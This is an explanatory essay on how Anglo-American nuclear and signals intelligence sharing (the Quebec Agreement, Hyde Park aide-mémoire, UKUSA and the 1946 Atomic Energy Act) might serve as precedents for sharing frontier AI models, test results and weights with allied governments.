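# Allied nuclear and intelligence sharing as precedents for sharing frontier AI information

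## What allies share when they share strategic secrets

Since the Second World War, the United States has given a few close allies some of its best-guarded information, including nuclear weapon designs and signals intelligence (information gathered by intercepting and decoding communications and other electronic signals). Governments now face a similar choice about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are mostly built by American companies. An agreement to share frontier AI with allies would have to settle what the allies receive, who makes the promise and who can withdraw it. The nuclear and intelligence arrangements settled these points in very different ways, and some arrangements lasted far longer than others.

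The sharpest contrast between intelligence sharing and nuclear sharing came in 1946, in American dealings with Britain. On 5 March, American and British representatives signed the pact now known as UKUSA, according to the *UKUSA Agreement Release* from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The two countries agreed to share "nearly every single piece of radio intercept material", according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. Less than five months later, the U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which made it a crime to pass "restricted data" to anyone with the intent of giving a foreign nation an advantage. Restricted data meant, roughly, everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing their explosive material, or generating power from it. The Act made no exception for Britain, even though British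 scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project and helped produce some of the data.

### Six things an ally can receive

"Sharing" is a loose word for at least six different transactions, and the 1946 contrast is hard to think about until they are separated.

Signals agencies distinguish between finished products, which are reports an official can act on, and raw data, which is intercepted traffic that no one has yet decoded, translated or put in context. UKUSA covered both, requiring each side to hand over all its raw traffic, end-product and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request". These terms come from a file of the London Signal Intelligence Board (LSIB), the British party to the pact, which holds LSIB's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) and the text as officials redrafted it in 1955 and 1956. An ally that gets the raw traffic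 doesn't have to trust another analyst's report, because it can redo the analysis and perhaps find something the first analyst missed.

In AI, the finished products are test results, which describe what a model did when examined, and incident reports, which describe a model causing harm, slipping its controls or being misused. The raw data is what an ally's own testers collect by running the model, which requires access to it. Hosted access lets testers use a model over a network on its developer's computers, but the developer can end that access at any time. Pre-release access lets government testers use a model before its release. In Britain, the government body that does this testing is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

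Test results alone may not be enough for an ally. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), which covers only defence cooperation, points out that current methods validate a deep-learning system relative to the specific context of the test and do not ensure that it will perform as expected elsewhere. A British ministry that reads an American test report therefore learns how the model behaved in American tests, but may not learn how it would behave in British use. The paper also describes the Pentagon's international test and evaluation agreements, which are probably the nearest older parallel to hosted access. Under these agreements, countries pay per use to run tests at each other's facilities, and the visitor takes home the measurements while the owner keeps the facility. One such programme already includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New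 Zealand.

Design knowledge, such as a weapon design, a plant process or a codebreaking technique, lets the recipient make the thing for itself. The AI counterpart is training methods, the choices of data, procedure and engineering that a developer uses to turn computing power into a capable model. Winston Churchill distinguished this kind of knowledge from owning the product when he returned to office in 1951 and argued that Britain "should have the art rather than the article", according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. His scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, soon convinced him that Britain had to go on making its own bombs and not rely only on the Americans.

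The "article" belongs with materials such as uranium, plutonium and weapon parts. In 1946 Congress treated these separately from information, in a clause that barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from distributing fissionable material to any foreign government. The closest equivalent in AI is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. An ally could run the weights without knowing how the developer had trained them, just as a government could store a bomb it did not know how to build. The analogy has one important weakness, though. Weights can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, whereas a country that ships uranium has that much less afterwards. A leak from one ally's computers could therefore give an outsider the whole model while the original owner kept its own copy, so for security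 purposes weights are more like secret information than material.

Joint staff are people from one country working inside the other's organisation. Engelsberg Ideas' *Five Eyes* notes that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has a liaison office on the executive floor of the NSA. For AI, this would mean a government seconding evaluators to another government's institute or to a developer. The Pentagon's test agreements already allow something close to this by letting the department assign military or civilian employees to foreign facilities for cooperative projects. Seconded staff learn a good deal that nobody writes down, and they still know it after they leave.

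Finally, an ally may get a say over use. The Quebec Agreement of 1943, the wartime pact on the bomb, required each country to obtain the other's consent before using the weapon against an enemy. Unlike the other five, a say over use only constrains what the partner does and gives the ally no object or information. The AI version would be consultation before deployment, in which an allied government hears about a planned release or military use early enough to object. Consultation is weaker than consent, and a draft agreement that blurred the two would make a later dispute likely.

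The form of sharing determines what an ally keeps when sharing stops. An ally with hosted access keeps its old test results but can no longer use the model. One that received the weights still has a working model, though newer models will overtake it. Design knowledge may be worth more than either to a country with the computers and engineers to use it, but very little to a country without them.

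### Who makes the promise, and who can end it

The same content can be shared under very different legal arrangements. The table gives the American legal position because the United States is the main supplier in every case that follows.

| Form of promise | Who makes it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | Congress, by passing another statute |
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate | Either country, on the treaty's own terms; in practice the president gives notice for the United States |
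| Executive agreement | The president, without a Senate vote or a statute | That president or a later one; Congress can override it by statute |
| Arrangement between agencies | The agencies or boards concerned | Either agency, or the government above it |
| Voluntary company practice | The company | The company, or its home government by legal order |

Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) lists three kinds of executive agreement that American lawyers recognise: agreements that Congress has authorised, agreements made under an earlier treaty, and "sole" executive agreements, which rest only on the president's constitutional authority. Only a sole executive agreement leaves Congress out entirely, and from here on "executive agreement" refers only to that kind.

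A president who makes a promise to an ally without involving Congress can act quickly and keep the promise secret, but Congress then has no obligation to honour it. The 1946 Act recognised only treaties approved by the Senate and international agreements "hereafter approved by the Congress". Franklin Roosevelt's wartime undertakings to Churchill were neither, and Brown writes that, from the American point of view, the Act supplanted all of them. A later statute can also override a treaty under American law, though the country may remain bound by the treaty under international law.

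A statute can also support sharing. U.S. law still prohibits any exchange of restricted data with other nations except as one section of the U.S. Code authorises. That section lets the president approve certain exchanges after determining that they will promote the common defence and pose no unreasonable risk to it. The 1958 nuclear agreement with Britain depends on such permission. An ally with this kind of agreement has Congress's consent on record, which Roosevelt's partners never had.

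The form of an agreement, however, does not reliably predict whether it will last. UKUSA was an arrangement between two intelligence boards, and it is still running. Its mid-1950s redraft allowed either party to terminate it at any time on notice, though it also reworded the opening to commit the two countries as a whole, not just the organisations on the boards. In 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that full atomic collaboration should continue after the war "until terminated by joint agreement", which on paper was a very firm commitment. But Roosevelt never disclosed the document to any member of his government, and Brown calls it a dead letter. Sole executive agreements can also last. Privacy International identifies two, a 1961 agreement with Britain on protecting classified information and a 1966 agreement with Australia on the Pine Gap intelligence base, and both appear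 to remain in force.

Partners can also narrow an arrangement without ending it. The U.S. State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information* include a 1950 policy statement in which the two governments favoured a "full and frank interchange" of military secrets, but either could exempt any newly developed field by notifying the other. Such an exception would be large for frontier AI, where most of what matters is newly developed.

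Voluntary sharing by companies has no real parallel in the older cases. In 1946 Congress had the president transfer the government's bombs, fissionable material and technical information to the Atomic Energy Commission, so the government that promised or refused to share these things also held them. Frontier models belong to companies, so a president who promised allies access to one by executive agreement would be promising something the government does not own. A company that lets a foreign government test a model may be doing so voluntarily, in which case it can stop. Its own government can also stop it through export control, the legal power to forbid or license the transfer of technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

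### Passing secrets on, and giving something back

Under the third-party rule, which appears in all the cases, a recipient may not pass on shared information without the originator's consent. Governments rarely publish the wording, but Privacy International obtained an example, the 1961 US-UK agreement on classified information, through a lawsuit. Under that agreement, the recipient government may not disclose the information to a third government without the prior consent of the government that provided it, and may not use it for any purpose other than the one for which it was provided. If the United States gives Britain a classified report and France asks for a copy, Britain needs US consent before sharing it.

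The rule makes it safer to share information because the originator keeps some control over where it ends up. But it also makes oversight harder. Some governments have read "third party" to include the bodies that supervise their own intelligence services. Under that reading, a domestic watchdog would need a foreign agency's permission to see what the agency shared. Privacy International thinks agencies are unlikely to give permission in practice and suggests adding an explicit exception for oversight bodies.

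If the rule were applied to AI, it would be unclear who counts as the originator of a test result that British officials produced by running an American company's model, a question that did not arise under the 1961 text. One version of the 1961 wording requires the recipient to respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets in what it receives. But only the governments can consent to onward release, so a company would have no say.

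Reciprocity means that each side gives the other something it wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. In the late 1940s Britain was receiving half the uranium shipped from the Congo, while the growing American weapons programme was critically short of it. Under a 1948 working arrangement, the United States got more of the uranium and Britain got some technical information. Reciprocity can end once one side has what it wants. Brown observes that when Britain pressed for complete collaboration the following year, the United States had already achieved what it wanted from the deal. The section of the U.S. Code that permits nuclear exchanges now requires a form of reciprocity, since it applies only while the ally is making "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security".

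### The cases

This section begins with the Quebec Agreement, the 1946 Act that cut it off, and the twelve years in which Britain largely went without American nuclear data, which show what a capable ally does after losing access. The US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement of 1958 restored nuclear sharing and is still in force. The section next covers UKUSA, which began as a British-American pact, took in Canada in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, and remains the foundation of signals cooperation between its two founders, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). It separately discusses occasions when these five countries, known as the Five Eyes, withheld intelligence from one another. It then turns to two events of 2026 that directly involve AI: the June order barring foreign nationals from two models made by the American company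 Anthropic, and the interruption of British government testing of American models.

The main reason for choosing these cases is that the partners are nearly the same in each. Britain and the United States shared a language and a wartime alliance, and often the same officials worked on both nuclear and signals matters, so general friendliness cannot explain why the nuclear exchange stopped and the signals exchange continued. Practice also varies within intelligence. According to Engelsberg Ideas, the partners share signals work by default but conduct human intelligence, the running of agents and informants, separately unless they agree to a joint operation.

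The same choice limits the conclusions the cases can support. Britain is the ally in nearly all of them, and it had uranium, physicists and codebreakers to offer. The United States has cooperated much less comprehensively on nuclear matters with France and other NATO members. An ally with less to offer than Britain had should probably expect terms closer to those given to France and the other NATO members.

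## The Quebec Agreement of 1943

Between 1940 and 1943 Britain went from leading research on atomic weapons to asking for a place in an American project. The Quebec Agreement gave it that place, along with a formal say over the use of the bomb. Several of its terms reflect how little Britain had left to bargain with.

### How Britain lost its lead

Early in the war, the most valuable secrets mostly went from Britain to the United States. In September 1940 Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who had overseen British air defence research, took a mission to Washington with some of Britain's best military technology, including the cavity magnetron, which made compact and powerful radar possible. The British government did not demand anything specific in return. It was short of factories and hoped that sharing its secrets openly would give it access to American ones. Members of the mission also discussed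 uranium with American physicists, who were then thinking more about nuclear power than about bombs.

In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists at Birmingham University, wrote the memorandum that started British thinking about a bomb. They calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Earlier estimates had run to tons. According to *Crucial?*, an article on Britain's part in developing the bomb, this result gave the British a stronger voice in talks with the Americans. A committee code-named MAUD took up the idea. Its July 1941 report set out the steps for building a bomb, suggested that one might be ready by the end of 1943, and called for continued collaboration with the United States.

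American officials hesitated at first, but in October 1941 Roosevelt proposed a joint effort to Churchill. This was probably the best offer Britain ever got, since it came while the British were still ahead. Britain responded coolly, which Brown attributes to a belief that it led in the science and to an imperial outlook that blinded the British to economic realities. Dependence was also a concern. Shortly before MAUD reported, Lord Cherwell had warned Churchill that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

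That was a reasonable worry, but acting on it made sense only if Britain could build such a plant itself. A year after the MAUD report, the country had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, code-named Tube Alloys, told Churchill that construction was out of the question in wartime. He called the pioneering British research "a dwindling asset" and advised merging with the Americans. In 1942 Britain asked for the merger it had passed up in 1941, but the Americans now saw little reason to agree. An opinion article in the UK Defence Journal estimates that by 1943 the American government had invested roughly twenty times as much as the British.

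### The rule of January 1943

Churchill believed that Roosevelt had already promised to share information without restriction. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), the two men agreed to this in June 1942 but did not put it in writing, which allowed the Americans in charge of the project to be ignorant of the policy, or to pretend to be. Anderson had also exchanged letters about the wider relationship with Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science. Bush chaired the Military Policy Committee, which supervised the bomb project. The committee's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), posted by the National Security Archive, states that Bush worded his letters so as "not to commit us in any way".

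The same report explains why the Americans wanted to restrict the exchange. Much of its reasoning came from James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's alternate on the committee. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces a letter Conant sent to Bush on 14 December 1942. The committee's report, dated the next day, repeats parts of the letter almost word for word.

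Conant reasoned that allies have only one reason to exchange military secrets, to help win the war they are both fighting. The British had said that neither Britain nor Canada could build plants to make the explosive material during the war, so American knowledge about production could not help them fight it. The Americans also needed little in return. British work on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235 by pumping a uranium gas through fine barriers, would be helpful but was not vital. According to the report, a group of able men assembling in Canada included perhaps the leading thinker on heavy water, a substance used in some reactors, but the project could survive losing them too.

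The committee also considered possible retaliation. Canada could withhold heavy water from a plant at Trail in British Columbia, which would slow the American programme "but not cripple it", because American plants would soon be making several times as much. The committee was less sure about the effect of losing Canadian uranium ore, since nobody yet knew how much ore Colorado could supply. It concluded that a complete halt to sharing would do little damage and would protect secrecy best, but that the British would object strongly. It therefore recommended sharing information only as far as the recipient could use it "now". In January 1943 Conant wrote a memorandum that made this the working rule.

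The rule's test put the partner that had stopped building at a disadvantage, even though the rule looks even-handed. Britain had no use for plant designs partly because it relied on the United States to build the plants. An ally that leaves American companies to build frontier AI models would do badly under the same test, because it could not use most of the information it might request.

### Churchill's appeal

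Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, had told Churchill that matters would be put right once the president got home from the Casablanca Conference in January 1943. On 16 February, Churchill complained to Hopkins in a telegram, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), that the American War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs".

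It took Churchill months to get an answer. The Office of the Historian's *List of papers*, an index to the American diplomatic documents, shows that Hopkins asked for details on 24 February and that Churchill sent him a history of the dispute three days later. Churchill asked again on 20 March, and Hopkins promised a reply soon. *The President's Special Assistant (Hopkins) to the British Foreign Secretary (Eden)* (1943) is a message of 15 April in which Hopkins told Anthony Eden that a full telegram would follow on Monday because the subject had "many ramifications". The message's editors found no trace of that telegram and presume that Hopkins never sent it.

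On 25 May Cherwell met Hopkins and Bush, Roosevelt's science chief, in Washington to discuss the exchange. Roosevelt and Churchill probably talked about it that evening. But according to an editorial note to Bush's record of the afternoon, *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting* (1943), Roosevelt apparently first learned the substance of the meeting on 24 June, when Bush told him. If so, Roosevelt probably discussed the exchange with Churchill without knowing what Bush had heard that afternoon.

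By the middle of 1943 Churchill had won Roosevelt over. Roosevelt overrode the committee's argument that the United States could finish the bomb without British help, though the argument still held. Anderson then went to Washington and drafted the agreement's articles with the Americans. Roosevelt and Churchill signed the final version at the Quebec Conference on 19 August. The officials who had argued against sharing still ran the project, so it fell to them to carry out the agreement.

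### What the agreement said

The agreement is a short text with a preamble followed by five undertakings, and Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives it in full. The preamble bases the whole arrangement on "our common safety in the present War". It states that pooling British and American brains and resources may complete the project sooner, and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources.

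In the first clause, the two countries promised never to use the weapon against each other. In the second, they promised not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". On paper, this gave Britain a veto over a weapon that the United States was largely paying for. The second clause makes no exception for emergencies and does not say who would give consent or how.

The third clause barred each country from giving third parties "any information about Tube Alloys" without the other's consent. This went further than the usual third-party rule, which protects only information received from a partner. Britain needed American permission even to tell France or Australia about discoveries made in British laboratories.

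Because the burden of production had fallen on the United States, the fourth clause let the president set the terms on which Britain could enjoy any industrial or commercial advantages after the war. In it, Churchill "expressly disclaims any interest" in these advantages beyond what the president considered fair, just and in harmony with the world's economic welfare. This was a large concession, because atomic power already looked possible and Britain was leaving its commercial future in the field to the president's judgment. Wellerstein notes that Bush and Conant thought the British wanted to join the project with postwar scientific and commercial prestige in mind. Signing away the commercial claims let Churchill show that he was not seeking the exchange of information for those reasons.

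The fifth clause set up the Combined Policy Committee in Washington. Its American members were Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, Bush and Conant. Field Marshal Sir John Dill and Colonel J. J. Llewellin sat for Britain, and C. D. Howe, a minister, sat for Canada. The committee would agree the programme of work in the two countries, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and plant, and settle questions about the agreement's meaning. It remained "subject to the control of the respective Governments", and the agreement set no voting rule.

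The agreement then set rules for exchange that narrowed as the information came closer to production:

- Members of the committee and their immediate technical advisers would exchange information completely, on every section of the project.
- Scientists doing research and development would have "full and effective interchange", but only with people in the other country working on the same section.
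- For the design, construction and operation of large plants, exchange would depend on "ad hoc arrangements" in each section of the field. The committee had to approve these, and the test was whether they would help finish the project as early as possible.

The last rule kept much of Conant's thinking. It replaced a near-ban on sharing plant information with case-by-case decisions, but these still depended on wartime usefulness. The agreement did not promise Britain finished bombs or a share of the explosive material. It also had no terms on how long it would last, how either side could leave it, or how the two countries would vet the scientists they sent each other.

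### What Britain actually received

Implementation started slowly. *America at war!*, a forum collection of wartime documents, reproduces a memorandum that Bush sent Roosevelt on 23 August, four days after the signing. If the transcript is accurate, Bush, who was responsible for the exchange on the American side, was still waiting for instructions about it.

The plant rule mattered most because the plants would produce the explosive and were taking most of the money. The report of December 1942 had estimated the cost of building them at about $280 million, out of $400 million for the whole programme. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, as the American effort became known, wanted as little exchange as possible. Robert Norris, quoting his own biography of Groves in a comment under Wellerstein's essay, says the ad hoc wording was just what Groves needed to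 withhold engineering knowledge while keeping to the agreement. One of Groves's first steps was to show the British a progress report. They were staggered by the scale of the American effort and could see how little the Americans needed their help.

Britain received more information where its scientists worked inside American laboratories. The table compares the January 1943 rule, as the committee had set it out in December 1942, with what happened after the Quebec Agreement.

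| Field | Rule before Quebec | Practice after Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation of uranium | No exchange, because Britain was not working on it | British physicists joined the work in California |
| Gaseous diffusion | Full exchange between the American firms and the British working on the same process | British specialists advised the American designers in New York |
| Plutonium and heavy water | Scientific research only, no plant designs | The plutonium plant at Hanford stayed almost completely closed |
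| Bomb design | No exchange | A British mission worked at Los Alamos |

The change in the last row was the largest. Before Quebec, the committee had wanted to keep the British out of the laboratory for bomb design. Afterwards, James Chadwick, the physicist who had drafted the MAUD report, led a British mission there that included Frisch and Peierls. Wellerstein is sympathetic to Conant's case on secrecy but says Conant was wrong to think the British had nothing to offer, because the mission made major contributions to building the bomb.

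Plutonium shows how hard it was to keep one part of the project closed while opening another. Apart from one visit by Chadwick, the British stayed out of Hanford, the plant that made plutonium. But the scientists at Los Alamos had to understand plutonium to design a bomb around it, so the British there learned a great deal about the material, though not how to run the plant. Conant had foreseen a version of this problem when he warned that the line between research and development was "nebulous" and that the same people often worked on both.

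He had also argued that restricting the exchange would make secrecy easier to keep, and events supported him. The British mission to Los Alamos was the most productive part of the exchange, but one of its members, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Wellerstein considers Fuchs the most significant of the wartime atomic spies.

Canada, which had uranium and heavy water, received a seat on the committee under an agreement that Britain and the United States had drafted and signed. Churchill proposed Howe for the seat in a letter to Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, on 11 August, and sent King a copy of the signed articles eight days later. The Churchill Archives Centre holds both letters. The consent clauses covered only the British and American governments, so Canada had a voice on the programme of work but no veto over the bomb. Canada hosted laboratories at Montreal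 and Chalk River, but even with the seat, Groves more or less excluded the Canadians from American information.

The two governments also bought uranium together. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust, which worked under the Combined Policy Committee to acquire uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel, outside American and British territory. Its main target was the Belgian Congo. Buying jointly kept the allies from bidding against each other and kept the ore away from everyone else. Three days before the Quebec signing, *Bruce to Curtin* (1943), a most secret cable from Stanley Bruce, Australia's representative in London, to his prime minister, had predicted "profound economic repercussions" after the war and said the Americans had gained control of the main deposits in Canada and the Congo. Britain depended on American goodwill under the information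 clauses, but the Trust gave it a claim on a material the Americans needed, and that claim later became its best bargaining chip.

### British consent to the use of the bomb

In July 1945 the Combined Policy Committee recorded that the British government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Hymans's *Britain and Hiroshima* calls it an underappreciated fact that Britain as well as the United States formally authorised the bombings. Harry Truman's officials had therefore continued to follow the consent clause after Roosevelt's death in April.

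It is unclear whether the clause gave Britain any influence. According to Hymans, British officials tried in 1944 to discuss with Washington how to use the bomb and how to control it after the war, but Churchill rebuffed them. In Hymans's view, Churchill wanted above all to integrate Britain with the United States and only dimly understood how revolutionary the bomb was. If so, he was unlikely to risk the partnership by refusing consent. Britain never did refuse, so it is unknown whether a refusal would have stopped the Americans.

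The committee gave the British a place in related discussions. Its minutes, signed by its American and British secretaries, Bundy and Makins, also cover what to tell Stalin about the bomb. If he pressed for immediate disclosure, the president might say he was not prepared to take the matter further for now. This consultation may have been more useful to the British day to day than a veto they did not intend to use.

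### The promise made at Hyde Park

The Quebec Agreement tied the exchange of information to finishing the bomb and left open what would happen afterwards. Roosevelt and Churchill discussed that question in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short aide-mémoire recording what they had agreed. The official American edition dates it 18 September, while other copies give 19 September.

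Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) transcribes the note, which has three points. In the first, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected telling the world about the bomb as a step towards international control, and said that the allies might "perhaps, after mature consideration" use it against Japan. In the second, they made the promise of post-war collaboration described earlier, for both "military and commercial purposes". In the third, they called for enquiries into the activities of Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had urged both leaders to consider openness.

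For Britain, the second point repaired two weaknesses in the Quebec text. It extended collaboration past the defeat of Japan, and it included the commercial side, which Churchill had given up a year earlier. But it set no rules for exchange and made no committee or official responsible for carrying it out.

Roosevelt's advisers knew something was happening but had not seen the paper. Within days of the Hyde Park meeting, Roosevelt called Bush to the White House and talked about post-war collaboration with Britain with Cherwell present. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush described the president's statements as "very general indeed" but said they "went very far". He felt unable to object in front of a British guest. On 25 September he told Stimson that Roosevelt seemed to have negotiated on the subject without consulting the Americans who had studied it, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum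 to Dr. Conant* (1944). In another memorandum to Conant, Bush said Roosevelt had done "an almost parallel thing" at Quebec in 1943.

After Roosevelt died, the American copy of his aide-mémoire with Churchill, in which the US had promised not to end collaboration alone, could not be found. It had been misplaced among his naval aide's papers and was found years later. An editorial note to the official American text of the aide-mémoire records that Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy before the Potsdam Conference of July 1945. The UK Defence Journal article adds that some American officials, including Groves, questioned whether the British copy was authentic.

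### Why neither paper held

Quebec and Hyde Park were both executive agreements that Roosevelt kept secret from Congress. The UK Defence Journal article treats them as binding only his administration, which seems right for Hyde Park but too simple for Quebec. Stimson, Bush and Conant knew what Quebec required because they sat on the Combined Policy Committee, and they were still in office when Roosevelt died. The committee kept meeting, and its handling of British consent three months after his death suggests that an executive agreement can outlive the president who made it if working officials know about it and have a routine for carrying it out.

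The legislators who wrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 had not seen the Quebec Agreement. They had funded the bomb without knowing that Britain held a veto over its use, and they could cut Britain off without knowing that a president had promised not to. The agreement did eventually come to look like a treaty. UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943), an entry in the British treaty records, shows that it was in force from the day of signature and printed as a command paper in 1954, and the Office of the Historian cites it from the American treaty series.

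If Roosevelt had asked Congress to approve the wartime agreements as written, it might well have kept some form of exchange but struck out the Quebec consent clause. When the administration had to disclose that clause to Congress's atomic energy committee in 1947, it caused unease, especially among those who regarded the bomb as the ultimate guarantee of American security. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, told Churchill in the early 1950s that the Act would never have happened had Congress known of the Hyde Park agreement. But he said this years after the event, while apologising to a man his law had harmed, so it is weak evidence that openness would have saved the exchange.

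## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the end of sharing

Japan's surrender left Britain without a clear claim to any more information under the Quebec Agreement. Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, later told Harry Truman that American officials had said the supply of information had to stop until the two governments made new arrangements. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper instalment of Truman's memoirs, gives this account and quotes and summarises the two leaders' telegrams. Attlee went to Washington in November 1945 to resume the exchange and came home with a written promise. Five months later Truman denied that it covered what the British most wanted.

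### The Washington memorandum

Shortly before the British went to Washington, Time reported that Churchill and Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had urged the House of Commons to accept a temporary American monopoly of atomic manufacture. But according to Brown, British officials had begun making contingency plans as early as September to produce plutonium. They wanted American engineering knowledge for plants in Britain.

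The visit produced three papers, and the later dispute was partly about how they related to each other. On 15 November Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, issued a public declaration asking the United Nations to set up a commission on atomic energy. They would not share practical atomic information more widely until enforceable safeguards existed, the Wanganui Chronicle reported in *Control of Atomic Energy* (1945).

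The next day they signed a short private memorandum. Its terms appear in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later briefing by Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser. The leaders said they wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" between the three countries. They agreed that the Combined Policy Committee and the Combined Development Trust, the joint uranium-buying body, should continue in a suitable form, and they asked the committee to recommend arrangements. They did not say what kinds of information the cooperation would cover.

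The third paper was a longer memorandum outlining an agreement to replace the Quebec Agreement. General Groves, still in charge of the Manhattan Project, and Sir John Anderson, who had come with Attlee, signed it. Brown writes that the new terms were meant to keep both the allocation of raw materials and prior consultation on the use of the bomb. He also lists Groves among the American opponents of those terms, along with Vannevar Bush and Secretary of State James Byrnes.

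The two sides were already reading the Groves-Anderson paper differently when the committee met in early December. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* show that Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, said there had been too little time to prepare a formal agreement and treated the paper as a preliminary working document. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, understood it as guidance on how to carry out what the three leaders had signed. The committee left the difference unresolved and appointed Groves, the British diplomat Roger Makins and a Canadian to draft the full text as an executive agreement. It chose this form, which had kept Congress out in 1943, even though Congress had already begun hearings on an atomic energy law.

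### What "full and effective" meant

The draft that came back was generous to Britain. Arneson, who calls it the American draft, reports that the three governments would have exchanged the information they needed for their atomic programmes. In an accompanying exchange of letters, Truman would have lifted any restriction on Britain's commercial use of atomic energy, a matter Churchill had left to the president's judgment at Quebec. The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a list of the American diplomatic papers, places the draft just before the committee's meeting of 15 February 1946.

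The American members then pointed out that Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires member states to register their international agreements with the organisation, which publishes them. Registration would have exposed a private atomic agreement between three countries just as they were asking the rest of the world to accept international control. The British suggested recording the new basis for cooperation in the committee's minutes instead of signing an agreement. The Americans, with Canadian support, answered that this would still change the basis set at Quebec and that the governments would still have to report it.

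Britain had meanwhile announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. According to Arneson, the announcement made American officials ask whether they should help build such plants in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. On 15 April the committee deadlocked. Its British members complained that cooperation was neither full nor effective, and that Britain was not getting what its programme needed. The Americans replied that nothing should endanger the talks at the United Nations.

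Attlee took the matter to Truman the next day. He argued that the November wording could mean nothing less than a full interchange of information and a fair division of the material. He said engineering knowledge had built up in the United States because the allies had agreed to put the plants there, so full cooperation required the Americans to share it.

Truman replied on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement had not obliged the United States to give Britain plant designs after the war, so any such obligation had to come from the November memorandum. He said nobody had told him that the memorandum was meant to create one. "Had that been done, I would not have signed the memorandum," he wrote. According to Arneson, Truman held that the phrase covered only basic scientific information. Truman added that he would not want anyone to say he had declared his support for international control one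 day and agreed to help build another atomic plant the next.

Attlee did not answer until 7 June. He wrote that British scientists had joined the American project believing that its knowledge would be freely available to them, and that this arrangement had let Britain concentrate on radar and jet propulsion. His government had made clear during the drafting that its own programme would include large plants. He was surprised that the Americans would not sign a new agreement, proceed on the old ones, or let cooperation continue by administrative action.

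Truman's reading of the Quebec Agreement was well supported, since it made exchange on plants depend on whether it would help finish the wartime bomb. His reading of the November memorandum has less support. The memorandum does not confine cooperation to basic science, and the later American draft linked exchange to each country's programme, which in Britain's case meant plants. Still, Truman may well have been sincere. Anderson and Patterson had worked out the text with their assistants, and a president could easily sign three general sentences without asking whether they covered reactor designs. Because the British had accepted wording vague enough for Truman to sign, they could not hold him to it.

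Canada stayed out of the argument. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, Acheson (1946) reported on 6 May that Attlee had urged King to take a strong position on what the disputed memorandum meant, and that King had declined. The Canadian embassy instead sent a letter citing Canada's practice of giving the Americans full information, including access for an American official stationed permanently at the Chalk River laboratory. Acheson thought the letter was a way to avoid interpreting the memorandum. Despite Canada's restraint, Congress made no exception for it either.

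### From "dissemination" to "control"

Congress was instead deciding who should run the American atomic programme after the war. The first proposal, the May-Johnson bill, gave the military a large role. Scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it because they thought military oversight would endanger research, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive site, describes how the bill lost support in late 1945, including Truman's. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a special committee on the subject, introduced a substitute that put a full-time civilian commission in charge.

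Brown notes that the first version of McMahon's bill offered some prospect of exchanging scientific information with other countries. Groves opposed the bill because he wanted more military involvement and objected to civilian custody of the bombs. He also thought its security provisions were weak, an objection that events soon strengthened.

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed a Soviet spy network in Canada. Truman, Attlee and King knew about it when they met in November. The public found out in February 1946, while McMahon's committee was considering his bill. Someone had told a Washington columnist that the Russians were after atomic secrets, and Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine* suggest Groves may have been the source.

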